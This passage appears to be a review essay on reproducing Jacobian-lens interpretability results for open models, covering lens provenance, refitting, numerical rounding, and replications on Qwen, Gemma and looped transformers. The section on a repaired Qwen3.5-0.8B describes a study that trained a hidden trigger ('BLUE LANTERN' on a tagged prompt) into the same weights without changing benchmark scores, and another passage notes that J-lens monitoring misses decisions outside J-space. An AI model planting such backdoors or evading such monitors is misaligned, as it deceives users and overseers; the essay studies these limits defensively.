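| Corpus | WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | pile-10k (documents from the Pile, a mixed corpus) |
| Prompts | 100 | 25 |
| Target layer | Not on the card | 62, the last but one of 64 (counting from 0) |
| Positions skipped at the start | Not on the card | 4 |
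| Numerical precision of the fit | bf16 (16-bit numbers) | Not on the card |
| Version of the fitting code | Not on the card | A commit identifier, inside the lens file |
| Where the record is | On the repository's card | Mostly inside the lens file |

solarkyle's card refers readers to a separate code repository for the missing details, but readers can recover one of them, the target layer, from the matrices. A lens describes how changes at one layer affect the target layer, so the matrix for the target layer itself must be the identity. Blank's lens has the identity at layer 62, so it gives exactly the same words as the logit lens there. If solarkyle's lens runs to the final layer, its matrix for layer 62 will instead contain the average effect of the last block. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this block specialises in next-token prediction, and left it out of their default lens.

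Both files are legitimate J-lenses. Anthropic's documentation describes about 100 prompts as usable, and 25 is more than the ten that were enough for the lens to outperform competing methods on Claude. But the files are different measurements of the same model. Blank's repository also has a second lens.pt for that model, called an R-lens, with the same layers, corpus and prompts. It differs only in how the gradients are computed, and Blank reports that this gives cleaner readouts in early layers.

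How different should we expect the two J-lenses to be? Part of the answer is sampling noise, which we can estimate. For the author of *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, fits of the same model on two separate sets of 25 prompts agreed with a cosine similarity of 0.987 (1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated). If both fits are the true average plus independent noise, the cosine is about 1/(1 + a), where a is the squared size of the noise relative to the squared size of the average. That gives a ≈ 0.0132 for 25 prompts and a quarter of that, 0.0033, for 100. For one lens of each size,

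cosine ≈ 1 / √(1.0132 × 1.0033) ≈ 0.992

This assumes Qwen3.6-27B is about as noisy as Olmo 3 7B, though their noise may differ by a fair amount. But if the two files agreed at only 0.95, the number of prompts would be an unlikely explanation, and the corpus, target layer or skipped positions would be more likely causes. Anyone can make the comparison without a GPU, because it needs only the two files.

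Most people will encounter Neuronpedia's lenses first. According to *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a demonstration that uses them, each lens is an average over 1,000 prompts. *olmo-3-7b-jlens*, a repository for lenses that are still being fitted, describes Neuronpedia's release format as the fit configuration plus tables of how the average converged. That is more than many lens repositories offer. The convergence tables are particularly useful because the settings alone don't show how the fit went.

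### Records that no software enforces

Solarkyle's card has a table that records a revision for each of the five models, but its sample code loads a Gemma model by name and downloads the lens without specifying a revision for either. The recorded revisions therefore have no effect on what the code runs. The loading functions accept a revision as an optional argument, so the fix is a few extra characters.

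The software may not report a mismatch either. The matrix multiplication works with any model whose layers and vectors have the right sizes. Solarkyle's collection includes a lens for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and another for an "abliterated" copy, which somebody edited to stop it refusing requests. The copy has the same architecture, so someone who used one model's lens on the other would still get a ranked list of words. *Miru Tracer Jacobian-Lens Adapters* explicitly warns that matching shapes do not make lenses interchangeable.

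Blank's approach of storing the record inside the lens file is better in one way, because copying the file also copies the record. If the record included the model's name and revision, a loader could refuse to continue when either differed from the loaded model's. But Blank's card lists a field for the model's name and none for its revision, so a loader could detect a wrong model but not a wrong version of the right one.

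Loading a lens file can also be a security risk. Blank's example opens the file with a safety check turned off, which lets a malicious file run code on the user's computer. A matching hash offers no protection if the original file was malicious. Miru Tracer's collection avoids this risk by using the safetensors format, which stores only numbers and text.

A record inside the file is still the author's own statement. The file's hash shows that nobody has changed the record since the author published the hash, but it doesn't show that the record is true. Blank, for instance, describes the settings as "paper-faithful". This is right about the target layer, but Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand sequences by default, not 25.

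Honest records can also describe a different lens from the one published. The documentation for the Qwen3-8B lens is among the most complete. It gives the corpus, which part of the corpus each machine processed, the skipped positions, the precision and the software library version. But the sample readout and table of diagnostics by layer that it includes come from a pilot lens fitted on 100 prompts, while the downloadable file is the final lens, fitted on 1,000. The author states this and suggests rerunning the diagnostics. Without that note, a reader could not have detected the mismatch by hashing the files in the repository.

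### Refitting the lens

The direct way to test a provenance record is to follow it and check whether it produces the same matrices. The Olmo lenses' author did this for Blank's Qwen3.5-4B lens. New code reproduced the lens with a cosine of 0.9984 across twelve concept tokens, and vector lengths agreed to within 0.2%. That is closer than the 0.987 between fits on separate samples of prompts, as expected if the original and the reproduction used the same 25 documents. This is good evidence that Blank's record for this lens is accurate, and some evidence that the records for the other seven, which share its recipe, are accurate too.

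Getting there took four wrong attempts, and none of them looked wrong. Each gave plausible numbers. The author found the mistakes only by comparing the results with the published lens, and lists four conventions that mattered:

- "Layer l" means the residual stream as it leaves block l. Using the stream that enters the block gives the neighbouring layer's matrix, which still matched the published lens at 0.96.
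- The target is the last layer but one.
- The average leaves out the first four positions of each text and also the last, which can affect no position but itself.
- The code averages within each prompt and then across prompts. Pooling all positions would give long prompts more weight.

The J-lens formula alone does not settle all of these. It also differs slightly from the code, which sums the effects on all later positions, while the formula averages them. For texts of equal length, this only multiplies the matrix by a constant, about 64.5 for 128 tokens with none skipped, and the normalisation step cancels it in the readout. The constant would not cancel in steering. If someone used one version of the vector with a strength tuned for the other, the push on the model in this example would be about 64.5 times too strong or too weak.

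High similarity scores like the 0.96 can mislead, because most of a layer's effect on the final vector is the residual stream passing through unchanged, and any two lenses share that part. Suppose one lens maps a change in the direction (1, 0) to (1, 0.5) and another maps it to (1, −0.5). The cosine between the two results is 0.6. Subtracting the part that passed through unchanged, (1, 0), leaves (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), which point in opposite directions. On Olmo, a model with random, untrained weights scored 0.509 against the trained model by the raw cosine and 0.008 after the subtraction.

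Some claims of validation are hard to interpret. According to the card for Festyve's DeepSeek lens, its fitting code was validated against a reference for the small model Pythia-70m, with cosines between 0.66 and 0.98 depending on the layer. Differences in prompts might explain the low end, but so might a wrong convention, since an off-by-one error in the layer can score 0.96, and we can't tell from the range which it was.

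Refitting a lens for a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers more often split their own prompts in half, fit a lens to each half, and compare the two. Prime Intellect, an AI company, did this for Inkling, a model with about 950 billion parameters. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* includes the merged lens and two half-lenses, each fitted on 125 Wikipedia prompts. Each half took 18.6 hours on eight H200 chips, so a complete refit would take roughly 300 chip-hours. The median similarity between the halves at the same layer was 0.997. Both halves are public, so anyone can recalculate that figure with very little compute.

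The measure here is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Elie Bakouch explains for lenses in *J-space, open models*. For each lens, one takes the lens vectors for a few thousand tokens, subtracts their mean, and makes a table of how strongly each vector points along each of the others. CKA is the cosine between the two tables. As reference points, Bakouch gives scores of about 0.997 for independent fits of one model and about 0.5 to 0.7 for two different trained models at matching depths.

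CKA compares only the relations between tokens, so rotating all the token vectors together leaves it at 1. For example, if a lens has the vector (1, 0) for token A and (0, 1) for token B, turning both by 90 degrees gives (0, −1) and (1, 0). CKA is still 1, but the lens now reads the activation (1, 0) as B instead of A. Two fits of the same model with the same code are very unlikely to differ by a rotation, so this hardly affects the Inkling result. But a high CKA between lenses from different codebases is weaker evidence that the lenses will give the same words.

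The bigger limit of a split-half test is that both halves share the same code, corpus and settings, so they would probably agree just as well if the code had captured the wrong layer. The 0.997 agreement shows that another 125 prompts from Wikipedia would have given almost the same lens.

Meeting a convergence criterion also doesn't establish that a lens's error is below the stopping threshold. The default fitter behind the Miru Tracer collection stops once each new prompt changes the running average by less than 0.2%, averaged over ten prompts. But any running average changes less as prompts are added, since the nth prompt has a weight of only 1/n. If prompts differ randomly, the remaining error is about √n times the latest change. The collection's lens for the smallest Qwen3 model stopped after 376 prompts, so its remaining error is about √376 × 0.2%, or 4%. This is small enough for most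 uses, but about twenty times the threshold. Convergence also varies with depth. *olmo-3-7b-jlens* includes a warning that shallow layers can stay unreliable even after 1,000 prompts, so a release should give a convergence figure for each layer.

The choice of corpus made little difference on Gurnee and colleagues' tests. Bakouch, who devoted one of six experiments to the corpus, attaches a caveat to the whole study that the matrix is an average over a distribution of text, so changing the text changes the measurement. These findings are compatible, because a lens can change without getting better or worse overall. The choice of corpus therefore matters much more for reproducing a particular readout than for getting a good lens. Bakouch does not claim expertise in the field and says an AI agent ran most of the work and wrote it up, so someone else should test the caveat, although it follows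 directly from the definition of the lens.

Text length can also matter, even when the lenses look alike. Bakouch measured how far ahead a small change to the model's activations keeps affecting its output. With 128-token texts, the effect of a middle layer in a Qwen model seemed to fade slowly, and after 96 tokens it was 56% as strong as after 12. With 4,096-token texts, it was 26% as strong. The lens matrices from long and short texts correlated at 0.996 and 0.987 in the two models tested. So a lens can be stable by the usual measure while a conclusion drawn from the same measurements depends on text length, which many lens cards mention only in passing.

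### Why the same files can give different numbers

Even with the right files, a rerun often won't reproduce the numbers exactly, because computers round, and the rounding depends on the order of additions. For example, bf16, a 16-bit format common for language models, can represent only even whole numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256. Adding the two 1s together first gives 258. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small processors, and the order of the additions can change with the chip, the software version, or the number of prompts it handles at once. Chips usually add in a more precise format, which reduces the discrepancy but doesn't eliminate it.

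For a lens, these differences are mostly harmless, and a check only needs a reasonable tolerance. Prime Intellect, for example, verified the merged Inkling lens to within about 0.00003. Precision matters more in tests of the fitting code itself, which change an activation very slightly and measure how far the output moves, because that movement is a small difference between two large numbers. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that 32-bit numbers were too imprecise to measure it in GPT-2's late layers. With 64-bit numbers, the lens code agreed with the direct measurement to better than one part in a million.

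Compressing a model changes far more than rounding does. Prime Intellect fitted the Inkling lens to the developer's official 4-bit version of the weights, so anyone who applies it to a 16-bit version is using it on a slightly different model. The lens may still work, and solarkyle's repository includes data from a test of this with 4-bit models. Even so, the record should include the precision of the weights as well as their revision.

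Sampled text is the hardest to repeat because a random seed fixes the random numbers but not the probabilities. If a token has a probability of 0.5001 on one machine and 0.4999 on another, a random draw of 0.5 will select it on the first and a different token on the second. Every later token then follows a different text. This is almost certain to happen somewhere in a solution thousands of tokens long, so we can expect a re-run to match only in its averages.

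### A repaired model that scored too high

A study from November 2026 shows that much can remain unexplained even when nearly everything matches. It concerns edited model weights rather than a lens, but the files and hashes work the same way.

At the start of that month, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab published an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model prone to endless loops of reasoning. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reports that Astra changed 0.016% of the weights and that accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The researchers released the repair and logs of the experiment.

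Mendoza-Smith (2026) reran the released repair in *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour*. Every edited tensor (block of weights) matched the hashes in the release. The rerun used the original dataset, prompts, sampling settings and grading code, and the grader gave the recorded verdict on all 400 published sample answers. The unrepaired model scored 7.7%, close to the published 7.9%. The repaired model scored 51.5% over 2,000 answers, about 3.5 points above the published figure. The 95% confidence interval for that difference was 1.6 to 5.3 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

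One known difference was the version of vLLM, the software that ran the model. Mendoza-Smith had used 0.33.0, and the original study 0.30.0. With the older version, the answers began with the same words as the published samples, but the score was still 2.6 points too high, with an interval of 0.8 to 4.5. The gap was 0.9 points smaller than with the newer version, but the first interval implies a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the change of version may have made no difference.

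The original researchers had split their evaluation into ten jobs, and the rest of the gap was concentrated in three of them. Mendoza-Smith noticed this only after seeing the results and could not explain it. Something may have gone wrong in those jobs, or the pattern may be partly a coincidence, since some of any ten jobs will contribute more to a gap than others. The hashes ruled out the most obvious explanation, a different set of weights, but could not identify the actual cause.

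The three-point discrepancy hardly affects the main result, because the repair raised accuracy from about 8% to about 50%. It would matter a great deal if a paper claimed a three-point improvement over a published score. Mendoza-Smith avoided the problem by running all the models in one environment with the same prompts and seeds and comparing them only with each other.

Mendoza-Smith's paper is mainly about a more serious limit on re-runs. Mendoza-Smith used gradient-based training to give new values to the same 130,188 weights that the repair had changed, so that the model would also write "BLUE LANTERN" whenever a prompt ended with a particular tag. The altered model did so on 268 of 283 tagged prompts and on none of the same prompts without the tag. It scored 50.5% on MATH-500, against 51.5% for the original repair, which is well within the noise. The phrase never appeared in 2,000 maths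 answers.

Re-running the benchmark would not have distinguished the honest version from the altered one, because a re-run checks only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. Comparing hashes does distinguish them, as long as the recipient already has the hash of the honest version. But if the altered version had been the original release, both its hash and its score would have matched.

The release also did not settle what the original experiment meant. Two objections apply whether or not the files are authentic. Willison reports that the programmer Matthew Honnibal called the paper misleading for conflating the ability to read raw weights unaided with the ability to edit a model with the help of code. Sean Goedecke argued that Astra's repair followed the steps a human researcher would have taken.

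### What a lens release should record

The Miru Tracer collection already requires contributors to give the exact model and its revision where available, the number of prompts averaged, whether the fit converged, any unusual settings or corpus, and the version of the tool. That is a good start, but two people could follow such a record and still fit noticeably different lenses. A release should contain at least the following:

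- The SHA-256 hash of the lens file, also printed somewhere that the repository's owner cannot quietly edit, such as the paper.
- The model's full commit identifier, the precision of its weights and the revision of its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The sample code should load these exact versions, and the loader should stop if they do not match the record in the lens file.
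- The corpus, its revision and the exact passages used, ideally as a file of token sequences with its own hash. "25 prompts from pile-10k" leaves open which 25 of the ten thousand documents.
- The conventions of the fit: the target layer, whether "layer l" means the input or the output of a block, the positions skipped, the length of the texts, the order of averaging, and whether the code computed the Jacobians exactly or estimated them.
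- The commit of the fitting code, the versions of its main libraries and the type of chip.
- Two half-lenses from separate prompts, with their similarity at each layer and the formula for that similarity.
- A few readouts with their numerical scores and a tolerance, computed from the uploaded file and labelled with its hash. Pilot results should carry the hash of the pilot lens.
- Every prompt that the authors tried, including those that gave nonsense, and the rule by which they chose the examples in the paper.

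Most of this takes almost no extra work, because the fitting code already has the information when it saves the file. The half-lenses also take little extra work if the author fits the two halves separately and then merges them, as Prime Intellect did. The list of failed prompts takes more discipline, because the author has to start it before the first interesting readout appears.

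## How the Jacobian lens fared on open models

Refitting a lens can show that its author documented it accurately, but not that the words in its readouts play a role in the model's computation. Showing that takes experiments like Anthropic's swap of "spider" for "ant". Researchers outside Anthropic have run such experiments on open models, so all the studies in this section test Anthropic's claims by replication on another model. A few also provide a different kind of check on results from outside Anthropic.

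Neel Nanda, in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, splits the paper into four claims:

- The scientific claim is that models have a "cognitive space", where they store some of the intermediate results of a computation.
- The methodological claim is that the logit lens and the J-lens can both find this space, and that the J-lens is better at it.
- The practical claim is that the J-lens is useful, for example to people who audit a model for hidden motives.
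- The philosophical claim is that the space is analogous to a global workspace in the brain.

Evidence for one of these can be irrelevant to the others. A lens could help auditors even if the comparison with the brain is bad. Nanda also distinguishes the cognitive space from the J-space, which only approximates it. For instance, many models have no single token for "twenty-two" but probably have an internal direction for the number, so the concept may be present even when the J-lens finds nothing.

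### The first replication, on Qwen 3.6 27B

Nanda ran the first replication with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, using an advance draft of the paper. Their lens used the same settings as Blank's published file, with 25 prompts of 128 tokens and the penultimate layer as the target. They skipped the first four positions because the activations there are unusually large.

They also wrote new test questions, since a question is only useful if Qwen can answer it. They scored readouts by the harmonic mean of the unspoken intermediate word's ranks, which gives the most weight to the best ranks. (Ranks of 1 and 1,000 have a harmonic mean of about 2.) They scored swaps by the change in the probability of the new correct answer. They compared both scores with those from the logit lens, the Chinese word for the intermediate step, and the answer itself.

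| Experiment | Result on Qwen | The team's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal report (swap the concept that the model is about to name) | Weak but positive | Qwen is a different and weaker model |
| Directed modulation (tell the model to think about something) | Moderate success | |
| Similarity between layers | Bands like those in Claude, but less clean | |
| Multilingual questions | Replicated, for readouts and swaps | |
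| Typos (find the correct spelling) | Replicated | |
| Association (name what a passage evokes) | Low scores, which the team counts as a replication | The test accepted only one answer, and related words ranked high |
| Multi-hop recall | Swapping the intermediate step worked, but swapping the answer worked better | The questions were too easy |
| Poetry | Failed | Experimenter error, or a weaker model |
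| Arithmetic | Failed | Experimenter error, or a weaker model |

Nanda's conclusion that the core claims held seems fair for the loosest version of the scientific claim, but the table leaves a lot of room for judgement. Scores on the association test were poor, but the team called it a success after looking through individual examples. They may well be right, but someone more sceptical could have called it a failure.

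The arithmetic failure may be due to tokenization. Goltsev (2026), in *The Model's Inner Stage*, tried the lens on the older Qwen2.5 and pointed out that it splits numbers into single digits. The intermediate result 21 therefore has no single token, so no lens vector can represent it. If Qwen 3.6 does the same, the lens would have missed the intermediate results even if the model had computed them correctly.

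### Why it matters that swapping the answer worked better

The multi-hop result matters most scientifically because multi-hop swaps are among Anthropic's best evidence that models reason through unspoken steps. If a model completes "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" by first working out "France" and then looking up its capital, swapping "France" for "China" should change the answer to "Beijing". But the answer could also change in a model that never works out the country first.

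Suppose the model represents places with four numbers, for Frenchness, Chineseness, being a country and being a capital. Then France is (1, 0, 1, 0), China is (0, 1, 1, 0), Paris is (1, 0, 0, 1) and Beijing is (0, 1, 0, 1). From the prompt, the model computes in parallel that the answer is French, (1, 0, 0, 0), and that it is a capital, (0, 0, 0, 1). Adding the two gives (1, 0, 0, 1), which is Paris, without the model ever representing France as a country.

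Now swap France and China using the formula from Anthropic's paper. The lens coordinates of the activation are 2/3 for France and −1/3 for China. Exchanging them amounts to subtracting the France vector and adding the China vector:

(1, 0, 0, 1) − (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 0, 1)

The result is Beijing, so the swap appears to work without any two-step reasoning. Swapping Paris and Beijing directly gives exactly the same vector, so if this alternative explanation is right, the two swaps should be about equally effective.

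In Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate step worked considerably better than swapping the answer. By Goltsev's account of the paper, it also took effect about 17% earlier in the network's depth. Anthropic ran follow-up experiments to rule out an alternative explanation. On Qwen, swapping the answer worked better. The team thinks this is because the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors are related.

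This explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing the result. Someone could easily test it by restricting the questions to pairs like "spider" and "8", where the answer has no obvious overlap with the intermediate step, and checking whether the order reverses. Until then, the multi-hop result on Qwen is compatible with both Anthropic's account and the simpler one.

The team also found something that Anthropic had not reported. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, including 什么意思 ("what meaning"). These tokens appeared in the readout for ambiguous text, such as crossword clues. At the end of a line of verse, they appeared shortly before "song" or "poem". Pushing the activations away from these tokens made Qwen worse at recognising puns and rhymes. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the altered model missed the pun and praised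 the nutritional value of eggs. The team tested only six prompts, chose the printed examples by hand, and found that ablating the tokens had little effect. The finding is still useful evidence for the scientific claim because the team was not trying to match an earlier result.

As for independence, Nanda reports that a coding agent did a good job of implementing the lens from the paper alone. But according to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, Blank's released lens files, which follow the same recipe, were fitted with Anthropic's own function.

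### A larger study of the same model

In September 2026, Wang and Reid ran eleven families of Anthropic's experiments on Qwen3.6-27B as a baseline for two less conventional models (*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*). They fitted the lens on 1,000 Wikipedia prompts with Anthropic's unmodified code and wrote their own code for the interventions. This is close to an independent replication of Nanda's results, because they took new measurements on the same model.

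| Experiment | Claude | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal report (the swapped-in concept reaches the top five) | 59–88% | 69% |
| Two-hop swap | 54–70% | 52% |
| One swap applied to many different questions | 40% | 42% |
| Reporting a concept that researchers injected | Usually succeeds | Never succeeds |
| Settling abruptly on one reading of an ambiguous input | Yes | Yes |
| Language of a passage readable only when relevant | Yes | Yes |
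| Bringing an absent concept to mind from its category | Yes | No effect |
| Words held in mind at once | About 25 | 0.7 |

The first three rows are very close to Anthropic's. The verbal report effect was also much stronger than the "weak but positive" one Nanda's team found, though the two teams measured it differently and Wang and Reid used forty times as many prompts to fit their lens. Qwen answered only 57 of the 90 two-hop questions correctly before any swaps, so 47 successful swaps is a good result.

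However, a success rate of 52% does not show which account of multi-hop recall is right, because an overlap between "France" and "Paris" would also produce successful swaps. Wang and Reid's ablations are more informative. Removing the direction for the concept in the question left 26 of 36 answers correct, removing the direction for the answer left 19, and removing the direction for an unrelated word left all 36. As in Nanda's swaps, interfering with the answer had more effect than interfering with the concept. But the difference is only seven answers, and some difference would be expected anyway because the answer's direction feeds straight into the output.

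The broad swaps, where one exchange should change the answers to many different questions, have a similar problem. For Qwen, Wang and Reid stored only the total, 80 of 192. For a smaller model, Ouro-2.6B, they stored the categories, and countries account for 33 of its 73 successes while numbers account for none. If countries also account for a large share of Qwen's successes, many of those successes could come from the answers' shared association with France or China.

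Unlike Claude, Qwen failed to report injected concepts. Wang and Reid injected about a hundred concepts, and the best one reached only rank 173 among Qwen's possible next words. Ouro reported them in 31% of cases. Its training required it to produce readable output at several intermediate points, and Wang and Reid suggest that this kind of training makes injected concepts reportable. That can't be the full explanation, because Claude also reported injected concepts, and they describe Claude as a standard transformer. Size or later training might explain the difference, but we can't determine which by comparing one model of each type.

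The low capacity figure probably has more to do with the lens than with Qwen. Wang and Reid gave the model lists of words to remember and counted how many appeared in the readout. When they counted by decomposing each activation into a few lens vectors instead, Qwen's figure rose from 0.7 to 2.0. They argue that the lens cannot show a word that the model is storing but not using, because a Jacobian measures only influence on the output. They refer only to the next token, which slightly overstates the limitation because the lens also averages over later tokens. But the general point holds, so a word's absence from the readout is poor evidence that the model no longer stores it.

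Some of what affects a model's behaviour lies outside the J-space. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a decision in which a model accepted in 46.7% of cases. The researchers took the difference between two internal states and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part left acceptance between 45.0% and 46.7%, whether they used 5 lens vectors or 200. Swapping the remainder reduced it to zero. A random change of the same size reduced it only to 35%, so general disruption explains only part of the effect.

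For Claude's verbal reports, Anthropic found the reverse. According to Goltsev, the J-space part of a concept carried 6–7% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the report 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping everything else. The two results are compatible because the scientific claim is that models keep some of their intermediate results in this space, and Nanda expected that they would not always use it. But anyone monitoring a model through the J-lens would miss the decisions that bypass it completely.

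### Small models and the problem of selectivity

Both Goltsev and the repository *JLence* applied the lens to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B with their own code. *JLence*, which also covers two Gemma models, credits its method to a blog post by Nikolenko, and the figures it tries to match are the ones in Goltsev's article. For the two Qwen models, *JLence* is therefore an independent replication of somebody else's replication, with new code and mostly the same prompts. The two agree well:

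| Measurement | Goltsev | *JLence* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B: probability of "Asia" as France's continent after the France–China swap | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 1.5B: probability of "Berlin" as Germany's capital, before and after the same swap | 0.48, 0.006 | 0.48, 0.008 |
| 7B: probability of "Asia" as France's continent after the swap | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 7B: probability of "Beijing" as Germany's capital after the swap | 0.002 | 0.005 |
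| 7B: agreement with the model's own prediction, J-lens and logit lens | 0.10, 0.03 (layer 20) | 0.107, 0.027 (layer 19) |

Bugs in either person's code are unlikely to explain numbers this close. Both people also found the same intermediate step. For a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, "France" and "Paris" appeared in the 1.5B model's J-lens readout by layer 9, while the logit lens gave nothing useful until about layer 22. The spider question was too hard for the 1.5B model. It gave a nonsensical answer, and "spider" never rose above rank 17,794, as we should expect if the lens shows steps the model actually takes.

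*JLence* reports reproducing five of six headline findings, but acknowledges in its repository that one of the five is anecdotal. That result compares a model's one-word answers about its feelings with the words in the readout.

The sixth finding is selectivity, the claim that flexible reasoning depends on the J-space while routine work such as continuing a text does not. On Gemma-2-9b, removing 40 J-space directions reduced performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, but removing 40 random directions reduced it by 31.8%. Performance on routine tasks fell by 17.4% with the J-space directions removed and by 42.9% with the random ones removed. If reasoning specifically needed the J-space, removing J-space directions should have hurt it much more than removing random ones.

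Swapping "Spanish" for "French" gave another negative result. On Claude, the swap changed the model's answer to "what language is this?", but the model kept writing in Spanish. On the open models, the swap changed the answer and also turned the continuation into fluent French.

*JLence* attributes the failure to the size of the models and to its cruder method, since Anthropic chose new directions to remove for each input. Size alone is not a very convincing explanation, because the results did not improve steadily with scale. The France–China swap is supposed to leave Germany unchanged, and it did so on the 7B Qwen model but not on the 1.5B one. On the 9B Gemma model, however, Germany's capital again became Beijing, with a probability of 0.72.

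Wang and Reid's study offers some support for selectivity at 27 billion parameters. The language of a passage was readable in Qwen's middle layers only when the task made it relevant. This is a readout, though, and the more demanding test is whether Qwen keeps writing Spanish after the swap. Selectivity matters to both the philosophical and the scientific claim, because a space that every process depends on would not be much like a global workspace. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports, as its title suggests, a more basic failure on GPT-2, which is smaller still.

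### Layer bands and how long a thought lasts

Anthropic divides Claude's layers into three zones: an early one where readouts are mostly noise, a long middle one that holds the workspace, and a late one devoted to the next word. Elie Bakouch looked for these zones in open models. Fable, an Anthropic model working as an AI agent, ran most of the study and suggested some of the experiments, so Anthropic both made the claims being tested and developed the agent that helped test them. The data is public, so others can check the calculations.

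The measure is again CKA, this time between two layers of one model. In symbols, let V hold the centred lens vectors of 4,096 common tokens, one per row, and let K = VVᵀ be their table of relations. For two layers A and B,

CKA(A, B) = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

where ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ multiplies matching cells and adds up the results, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared cells. For example, take three tokens and vectors with only one number each. Layer A places the tokens at 1, −1 and 0, and layer B places them at 1, 0 and −1. The only cell that is non-zero in both tables is the first, where both have a 1. Each table has four non-zero cells of size 1, so each norm is 2, and CKA = 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25.

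Comparing all pairs of layers in this way gives a map in which similar layers form blocks. Bakouch found a block near the input, a long middle block and a small block near the output, with boundaries that recur across the experiments. In one experiment on six models, the share of a small change that reaches even the next token dropped sharply at about 60–70% of each model's depth. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) applied a similar lens to the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B and found the split between early and late layers even when the lens was fitted on one prompt. The pattern with 100 prompts was close to the one with 1,000, so the blocks are unlikely to come from too little data.

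The number of blocks is less certain. Nanda's team saw four or five on Qwen 3.6 27B, and two or three overlapping ones made up the workspace. A modified lens from researchers in the same circle shows only two or three in total on that model. Open models clearly have some division by depth, but the count depends partly on the lens.

Bakouch also tested the more ambitious idea that the middle layers keep thoughts active. If they do, a small change there should affect the output for many tokens, and for longer than a change anywhere else. The longer texts weakened the evidence for this by cutting the ratio from 0.56 to 0.26, although the slow fading in 128-token texts had seemed to confirm it. Short texts can mislead because only changes made in the first thirty or so positions have 96 tokens left to affect, and early positions can be unusual. Beyond 128 tokens, the effect followed a power law,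 weakening by the same proportion each time the distance doubled, and showed no plateau out to about 1,500 tokens.

In the longer texts, changes in the early layers also clearly faded most slowly, followed by those in the middle layers and then the late ones. This contradicts the prediction that the middle layers have the longest-lasting influence. It is weak evidence against the philosophical claim, at least for anyone who takes "holding in mind" literally. It is hardly any evidence against the scientific claim, which concerns steps within the computation of a single token. A transformer can also keep a thought available by attending to an earlier position, so it doesn't need this kind of lasting influence.

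Workspace theories of the brain usually involve recurrence, meaning signals that circulate repeatedly, whereas a standard transformer passes through its layers once. Two of the models Wang and Reid tested, Ouro and Huginn, reuse the same layers several times. Both had readable concepts that affected their answers when changed. Ouro rebuilt its concepts on each of its four passes, and a swap succeeded in 21% of trials when confined to the second pass, against 38% when it covered the second through fourth. Huginn kept a concept readable through all sixteen passes, but only because it received the input again each time. When the researchers cut off the input after the eighth pass, the concept disappeared almost immediately. Recurrence therefore does not prevent something like a workspace from forming, but neither model holds a concept without rebuilding it or receiving the input again, although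 the analogy with working memory would suggest that they could.

### Improved lenses as evidence about the original

People who try to improve a method usually have to get the original working first, so their comparisons also test the original. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* is the best example. The R-lens changes how the software computes the derivatives, which pass backwards through every layer and can pick up errors before reaching the early ones.

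One change applies where the model multiplies two signals, y = a × b. Suppose a = 2 and b = 3, so y = 6. If each signal gets credit equal to its value times its derivative, a gets 2 × 3 = 6 and b gets 3 × 2 = 6, for a total of 12, which is double the output. The R-lens halves both credits. It also treats some factors as constants, including the one that normalises the size of the vector. These changes don't affect the model's output.

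The researchers compared the lenses on five kinds of prompt in several Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek models. The R-lens put the right intermediate word in its top ten more often on every model except the smallest of each type, and its lead grew with model size. On "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens gave "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens did not until layer 14. The researchers also removed the direction for the intermediate word on 30 questions. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the others.

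The R-lens had its largest lead over the J-lens on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where the comparison may be somewhat unfair. According to Blank's description of the released files, the team tried several versions of the R-lens for this model and one other, and kept the one with the best readouts. The J-lens had no such tuning. If the team chose the version using the same prompts as in the comparison, part of the lead comes from that choice.

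The R-lens supports the methodological claim that activations can be read through their average effect on the output, but shows that Anthropic's version misses things. It also weakens Anthropic's account of the early layers, because if a better lens finds "Japan" at layer 2, the noise in those layers comes at least partly from the J-lens. The R-lens does not independently confirm Nanda's replication, however, since Blank worked on both sets of lenses and used Anthropic's fitting code.

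Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++ lens builds on the R-lens and also filters out apparently spurious words. They explain that Anthropic's average gives equal weight to every position in a text, including some with very noisy derivatives. Lindsey is an author of the original paper and the results are preliminary, so others need to test the improvement. But Yan, Ding and colleagues at Alibaba had already reached a similar diagnosis in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026). They measured how strongly each position affects later ones in Qwen3-8B and found that a small minority accounts for most of the total effect. Keeping only the top 10–20% of positions gave considerably better readouts. Two groups using different methods found the same weakness, which is good evidence that it is real.

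Yan and colleagues also offer a theory of why the lens works. Suppose a function f turns an activation h into the average of the model's later final vectors. If activations follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, then

average Jacobian = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

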